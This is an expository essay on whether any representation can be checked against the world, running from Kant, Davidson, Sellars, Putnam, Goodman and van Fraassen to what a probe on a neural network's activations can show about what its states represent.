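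This is a version of the Swampman case that could actually happen. A defender of historical accounts could accept the result, just as we accept that a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. But if content depends on history, probes and edits alone can't settle what a network's states represent, because they give the same results on identical networks. The researcher also needs a record of what the training rewarded.

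The Platonic hypothesis holds that capable models converge on one picture of reality. Landau and Keren also argue that agreement between models does not determine what their states represent. Two models that both mistake horses in bad light for dogs will agree perfectly, and no similarity score can show whether their shared state represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". Landau and Keren present the finding by Gröger's group that larger models agree more by chance as a practical case of the disjunction problem. That connection seems loose, because even a perfect correction for chance would not rule out either reading of the dog state.

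They would instead have researchers find the particular states that carry content, work out which parts of the network use them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task. The edits to the Othello network's internal board, and the later study of its neurons, do part of this. But the game records in those experiments were complete, so the board and the list of moves always agreed. If the records occasionally left out a move, as with the walker, the two would sometimes differ.

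## Whether any standard lies outside all representations

An experimenter who left moves out of the Othello records would need a fuller record to tell which were missing, so this check too would test one representation against another. Some philosophers conclude from this that nobody can ever compare a representation with the world. Others conclude that the world is no particular way apart from how people represent it. A third group thinks neither conclusion follows.

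### The unknown witness

The classic statement of the problem is in the *Logic* (1800), a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from Immanuel Kant's lectures. Truth is supposed to be the agreement of a cognition, here meaning a judgment such as "the cup is on the table", with its object. A person can compare the judgment with its object only by cognizing the object, which produces another judgment. So all anyone can decide is "whether my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object". The handbook compares this to a man in court who calls a witness nobody knows, and the witness tries to establish his own credibility by vouching for the man who called him.

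Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. Truth is the agreement of a judgment with its object.
2. To establish whether a judgment agrees with its object, one must compare the two.
3. Nobody can compare a judgment with its object.
4. So nobody can establish which judgments agree with their objects.
5. So nobody can establish which judgments are true.

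The last two steps follow from the first three, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus accepted the conclusion. Putnam rejected the first premise. George Berkeley thought the third was true only if objects exist independently of minds, which he denied.

Vanzo argues that Kant's answer resembles Berkeley's. The argument concerns only judgments that need observation to settle, unlike "all humans are animals", which the meanings of the words are enough to establish. On Kant's view, objects in space and time depend on how human minds represent them, so perception can inform us about a cup. We may accept a perceptual judgment if it fits with others under causal laws, which is also how we tell waking from dreaming. Kant thought there may also be "things in themselves", which don't depend on our minds, and he did not reject the third premise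 for those. He therefore agrees with the skeptic about whether we can know a cup that doesn't depend on human minds.

### Comparing by means of a judgment

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone believes that a room contains eight chairs, and then counts them. Counting compares the belief with the chairs themselves, even though the result is another judgment. If the room had contained seven chairs, a careful count would have come to seven, whatever the person believed beforehand. This makes the count a useful check, unlike the testimony of the witness in court, who would say the same thing whatever had happened.

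The second premise is doubtful too. In *A Realist Conception of Truth* (1996), William Alston separated what truth is from how anyone tests for it. The statement that gold is malleable is true if and only if gold is malleable, whatever evidence anyone has. So someone with a good reason to think gold is malleable, such as having watched a goldsmith hammer it flat, has an equally good reason to think the statement is true. They don't also have to compare the statement with the metal.

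A skeptic can still object that the new judgments are no more certain than the old one, since the observer may be dreaming or the light may be bad. On Vanzo's reconstruction, the witnesses' agreement then gives us no reason to believe the original statement, because we have no better reason to believe the witnesses. But a source can support a claim without being more reliable than whoever made it. The calculation for two agreeing models applies to any number of independent witnesses. If each answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 60% of the time, and both answers were equally likely at the start, then an answer they all agree on is right 69% of the time with two witnesses, 88% with five and 98% with ten. If each is right half the time, the answer they agree on is right 50% of the time however many there are. So the argument works against sources that have no credibility or merely repeat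 each other, but not against independent sources that are only fallible. This leaves open where a source gets its initial credibility.

### Repairing a ship at sea

Coherentists answer that every belief gets its credibility from other beliefs. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, wrote in 1932 that we are like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, never in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Neurath applied this even to reports of observations, which scientists may throw out if they conflict with too many other beliefs. Thermometry developed similarly, with Regnault relying on mercury thermometers that he had already discredited.

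Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, objected that a fairy tale without contradictions would then be as true as a chemistry textbook. Kant had a real example of the same problem in Christian Wolff's philosophy. According to Vanzo, he considered it a model of systematic order but full of false principles, wrong definitions and bad proofs.

The fairy tale refutes some versions of coherentism but not others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* distinguishes the coherence theory of truth from coherentism about justification, which is only about when a belief is reasonable. Strong coherentists hold that membership in a coherent system is both necessary and sufficient for a belief to be justified. The fairy tale meets that condition, yet believing it would not be reasonable. A weaker view is only that coherence is necessary, and the fairy tale does not refute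 that.

Donald Davidson made the best-known modern case for coherentism. Constantinescu's *Davidson's Coherentism* summarizes his view as the claim that nothing can count as a reason for a belief except another belief. On this view, experience causes our beliefs but doesn't justify them. Touching a stove may cause someone to believe that it is hot, but the burning sensation isn't true or false, so it can't agree or conflict with a belief. If we ask for the person's reason, they will give another belief, perhaps that only hot things hurt like that.

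Davidson also answered the fairy tale by arguing that nobody could have mostly false beliefs. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he is probably right about the mast and just uses the word "yawl" differently. To work out what people mean, we have to assume that they are right about most things, and we can recognize a mistake only against that background of agreement.

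But the listener has to judge what is right, and Davidson accepts this when he says that we match a speaker's sentences to conditions that obtain "in our own opinion". Two physicists in 1880 would have understood each other even though both wrongly believed in the ether. Davidson could reply that they were right about rain, trains and bread, and that most of anyone's beliefs are of this kind. But his argument only supports the claim that most beliefs are true, and a researcher checking an internal state usually wants to know whether it is right about one particular fact.

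Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, thinks both philosophers' theories are better understood as accounts of justification than of truth. Davidson came to regret the word "coherence". According to Glanzberg (2018), in *The Concept of Truth*, he also endorsed a version of the correspondence theory at one point and later emphatically rejected it. In "Afterthoughts" (1987), quoted at length in a philosophy forum thread (ZzzoneiroCosm 2019, *Davidson*), he withdrew the comparison objection. He now thought the objection misleading, partly because nobody had explained what correspondence would be, and partly because it assumes that we must be able to tell when a belief is true. Alston also rejected that assumption, though he disagreed with Davidson about correspondence.

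### The tie shop

Other philosophers think that experience can justify a belief directly. In 1939 G. E. Moore offered to prove that there is an external world by holding up one hand, saying "Here is one hand", and then doing the same with the other. According to Sankey's *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, interpreters disagree about how the proof works. Some think it rests on perceptual evidence, while others think Moore's point was that "here is a hand" is more plausible than any philosophical premise someone could use against it.

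In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that perception could be a foundation of this sort, which he called the myth of the given. The "given" in experience is supposed to support other knowledge without needing support itself. A bare sensation can't support other knowledge because it makes no claim. A perception that does make a claim, such as "this is green", requires the concept of green, and having that concept requires other knowledge.

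Sellars illustrated this with John, who sells ties in a shop with new electric lights. John says a tie is green, but out in the street it turns out to be blue. He learns to say in the shop that such ties "look green". Even this report depends on his knowing which kind of light shows colors as they are. For Sellars, "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker also knows that his saying so, in good light, is a reliable sign that something green is there.

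That requirement is probably too strong, since a small child seems to know that a ball is red without knowing anything about lighting. But Sellars accepted that John sees the ties. The tie itself prompts John's report, and he doesn't infer the color from anything. Sellars denied only that the report could count as knowledge independently of John's other knowledge, and he thought scientists could question any claim, though not all of them at once.

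A thermometer reading is also evidence only for someone who knows how the thermometer behaves. The court has no such knowledge about Kant's witness. If it knew how he came to be at the scene and how good his eyesight was, his testimony would count as evidence.

John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), thought Davidson had conceded too much. He argued that if experience only causes beliefs, nothing we perceive could make a belief reasonable or unreasonable, and it is hard to see how our beliefs could be about the world. He proposed that we perceive such things as *that the tie is blue*, which can be a reason for believing it. On this view, the third premise fails for ordinary perception, but the judgment and the perception use the same concepts.

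### Counting the parts of a line

So far the question has been how we could know that a judgment matches its object. A more radical view is that objects themselves depend on how we describe them. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argues for it with a world that consists of one straight line. He gives three descriptions of it:

- The line has segments as parts, and also infinitely small parts called points.
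- There are only segments. Talk of points is shorthand for talk about sets of segments that shrink toward a location.
- There are only segments whose endpoints are at rational numbers (fractions such as 1/3). The others are shorthand too.

A traditional realist might insist that only one of these is correct. More flexible realists accept all three as equivalent, just as the Mercator and polar projections are both good maps of the earth. Putnam thinks this concession weakens realism more than it seems to. Whether points are objects now depends on the description. So does the number of objects, because the third description has only as many segments as there are whole numbers and the other two have more objects. If enough properties depend on the description, we can say nothing about what the line is like in itself.

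Putnam credits this point to Nelson Goodman, who developed it in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978). In Goodman's example, the sun moves in one frame of reference and stands still in another, and the question of how it behaves apart from every frame has no answer. Goodman accepted many "right versions" of the world but rejected those that are inconsistent or don't fit what we observe. His critic Israel Scheffler objected that people made the word "star" but didn't make the stars. Constellations fit Goodman's account better, since the seven stars of the Big Dipper are one thing only because people group them together.

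Putnam called his own position internal realism. It holds that objects exist only within a scheme of description, and that a statement is true if it would be rational to accept it under ideal conditions. On this view, truth can differ from what people accept now. It was once reasonable to believe that the earth was flat, but it was never true, because better evidence would have ruled it out. Sankey quotes Putnam as saying that there is "no God's Eye point of view that we can know or usefully imagine". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incoherence of Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam thought that the skeptic and the traditional realist both mistakenly imagine a place outside every language from which someone could compare our words with the world.

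Putnam thought that his view also refuted extreme skepticism. He argued that if we had always been brains in a vat, fed experiences by a computer, our word "vat" would have no causal connection with real vats. It therefore wouldn't refer to them, and the sentence "we are brains in a vat" would be false. This argument depends on a causal link between words and things, which his critics accepted. It doesn't rule out that someone learned English normally and was recently put in a vat.

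### Realist replies to Putnam

Sankey collects several replies to internal realism. Michael Devitt defines realism as the view that most of the physical things recognized by common sense and science, such as stones, trees and electrons, exist independently of minds. This definition doesn't involve truth, a complete description of the world or a fixed number of objects, so the three descriptions of the line don't count against it. Ian Hacking makes a similar point with the physicist Arthur Eddington's two tables. The wooden table and the swarm of atoms reflect different ways of dividing things up, but both exist whether or not anyone thinks about them.

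Sankey also denies that a realist needs a God's-eye view, because realism is a hypothesis that people form about their own situation, from within it. Biologists study how an animal's perceptions relate to its surroundings, and psychologists do the same for humans. A person can likewise notice that a colleague has misread a dial without leaving the human point of view.

Alan Musgrave's objection concerns Putnam's idea of truth, in Brian Ellis's version. Suppose a statement is true if and only if it is epistemically right to believe it. "Electrons exist" is also true if and only if electrons exist. Together these imply that electrons exist if and only if it is right to believe that they do, and Musgrave thinks this makes electrons depend on thought. But the equivalence could also hold because ideal inquirers would always find the electrons that are there. In that case the electrons would explain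 what the inquirers accept, which is the realist's view.

Facts that have left no trace are a harder case for Putnam. On a particular morning, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head, and no evidence will ever show which. Internal realists can say that there is no fact of the matter, which is hard to believe, or that the ideal conditions include someone standing there and counting. But what that person would accept depends on how many hairs there were, so the number has to be settled first.

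Putnam gave up internal realism around 1990, and in *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* (2015) he rejects it by name. He holds there that our claims are true or false, not merely successful, and that their terms usually refer to real things. His change of mind isn't an argument against the view, and the example of the line still has to be explained. A realist can point out that half of the line is longer than a third of it under all three descriptions. Such facts have to be stated in some vocabulary, but they don't vary with it. Putnam worried that there might be too few of them, and he gave examples from physics, such as treating fields as objects or doing without them. The examples show that more properties depend on the description than one might expect, but not that all of them do.

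### Closets, oceans and languages

Davidson rejected the way both sides framed the question. In the 1973 essay, he argues that the idea of a conceptual scheme makes no sense if it means a system of concepts that people impose on neutral material. He assumes that a scheme goes with a language, so two schemes differ only if people can't translate one language into the other. The usual reasons for calling an untranslatable activity a scheme are that it organizes reality or experience, or that it fits them.

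Davidson objects that we can organize only something that already has parts. We organize a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and we would be baffled if told to organize the closet itself but not its contents. Similarly, a language that organizes experience has to pick out events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, so it must be very like our own.

Davidson thinks that "fitting" the evidence adds nothing to the idea of truth either, because a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is true. A rival scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable. But we understand truth in a foreign language through statements like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which "snow is white" translates the German sentence. He concludes that we cannot understand truth apart from translation, so we can make no sense of such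 a scheme.

Partial failures of translation are common, but we can recognize them only because most of the language translates well. Even then, Davidson sees no clear line between different concepts and different opinions. He argues that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say they are the same, so he doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme. If we give up the split between a scheme and the world, he says, we regain "unmediated touch" with the ordinary objects that make our opinions true or false.

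If this is right, it is a problem for Putnam as well as for relativists. *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* (2025) finds internal realism largely unsatisfactory because it depends on the idea Davidson attacked. The three descriptions of the line seem to illustrate the problem. Anyone can translate "point" into talk of shrinking segments, so by Davidson's standard the descriptions belong to the same scheme. Putnam could answer that there are many equally good translations. A point could be a series of segments each half as long as the last, or each a third as long, and nothing about the line makes either choice better.

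Davidson's argument is weakest where it moves from what we could recognize to what there could be. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They couldn't understand Maxwell's equations, and if one of them argued that nothing true could be beyond their understanding, he would be wrong. Other beings might likewise understand truths that we never could. Davidson's argument seems to work better against the claim that scientists before and after a revolution "live in different worlds", since historians who make such claims go on to describe the old theory in modern terms.

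W. V. Quine described science as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges, a picture that Davidson criticized, among others. In his 1981 reply, Quine agreed that experience doesn't make sentences true, but held that it warrants our believing them, so a theory of evidence needs experience even if a theory of truth doesn't.

### From the check to the thing checked

Most participants in this debate agree that every check uses some concepts, vocabulary or instrument. They disagree about whether this shows that the thing checked depends on them too. That conclusion doesn't follow from this fact alone. A photograph of a mountain has to be taken from somewhere, but the mountain's height doesn't depend on where the photographer stands. In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. The winning argument was that we can know things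 only through our own forms of perception and understanding, so we can't know them as they are in themselves.

The scheme does determine which questions we can ask and which answers are possible. On the five-position line, a researcher may describe the walker's position with five numbers, the two labels "end" and "between", or the single label "somewhere on the line". Suppose the five positions are equally common, and someone who knows nothing about the walks tries to label 20 of the walks correctly.

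| Vocabulary | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| Five positions | 1 in 95 trillion |
| "End" or "between", always guessing "between" | 1 in 27,000 |
| "Somewhere on the line" | Certain |

The researcher's choice of vocabulary therefore determines how much a match can show. But choosing the five numbers doesn't determine whether the walker is at 2 or 3. A prediction of 2 can be wrong, and the researcher could rule that out only by adopting a vocabulary in which no prediction could count as wrong.

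Vanzo explains that Kant regarded perceptual judgments as involuntary. A person who looks at a red chair in ordinary light can't help judging that it is red. We supply the concepts of red and chair, but we don't choose whether they apply. We are often surprised, which wouldn't happen if our beliefs alone determined what was true.

Surprise doesn't prove realism, though. People invented chess, yet its positions still surprise players because the rules have consequences that nobody foresaw. Putnam never denied that experience constrains belief, as he required our beliefs to cohere with our experiences as we describe them. Goodman thought that a version of the world could be wrong. So failed predictions rule out the view that thinking makes things so, but they don't settle whether the source of the surprise exists independently of all minds. Devitt's realism offers the simplest explanation of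 these failures, that the things were there before anyone described them. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it won't persuade someone who finds the alternatives equally good.

Bas van Fraassen, in *Scientific Representation* (2008), accepts that all representation is from a standpoint but doesn't think this cuts us off from the world. A map is useless to hikers who can't tell where they are on it, and more detail won't help, because the hikers have to supply "we are here" themselves. Measurement also has a standpoint, since it shows how a thing appears in a particular set-up.

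Van Fraassen then considers the objection that scientists compare their theories only with their own record of the phenomena, never with the phenomena. He replies that for people who made the record and stand by it, claiming that a theory fits the record is no different from claiming that it fits the phenomena. It would be absurd for them to say, "My theory fits the deer population as I represent it, but I have no idea whether it fits the deer population." Others may doubt the record, and its makers may later doubt it too, but if they do, they have to stop relying on it. This seems to be the best answer to the comparison objection for practical purposes, though it doesn't show, and wasn't meant to show, that the record is right.

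### After a probe matches its labels

Suppose a probe predicts from a network's activations whether a mineral conducts electricity, and its predictions match laboratory labels for 970 of 1,000 minerals not used to train the probe. The positions in this debate differ on what an experimenter can say about that result and about the chance that the labels are wrong.

| Position | What the match shows | Could the labels be wrong? |
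|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Two representations agree | Yes, and nobody could find out |
| Coherentist about justification | A reason to accept that the state is usually right, if the labels fit the rest of what we believe | Yes, if they clash with enough other beliefs |
| Sellars | Evidence about the minerals, because we know how reliable the laboratory is | Any of them, though we can't question everything at once |
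| Putnam, as an internal realist | Evidence of what ideal inquirers would accept in this vocabulary | Yes, but not if they would survive ideal inquiry |
| Goodman | The state fits one version of the world, and other right versions may sort minerals differently | Yes, by the standards of that version |
| Davidson | Evidence about the minerals themselves, with no scheme in between | Yes, against a background of mostly true beliefs |
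| Devitt and Alston | Evidence about minerals that would conduct or not without any laboratory | Yes, even if nobody could ever find out |
| Van Fraassen | The state fits the minerals as this laboratory measures them, which for those who stand by the measurements means that it fits the minerals | Yes, but whoever says so has stopped relying on them |

All of them except the skeptic would have the same reason to measure the 30 disagreements again, preferably with a different kind of instrument. The positions differ on whether a label could pass every possible test and still be wrong, and no experiment could find such a label.

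The choice matters more for labels such as "harmful" or "fair". Sankey points out that realists are usually realists about only some kinds of thing, so a researcher can believe that conductivity doesn't depend on what anyone thinks without believing the same about fairness. If fairness is partly a matter of what people would agree on after reflection, Putnam's idea of ideal acceptance may describe the standard better than Devitt's realism does. In that case, asking the labelers to think longer and hear objections would improve the standard itself, whereas for conductivity it would not replace another measurement.
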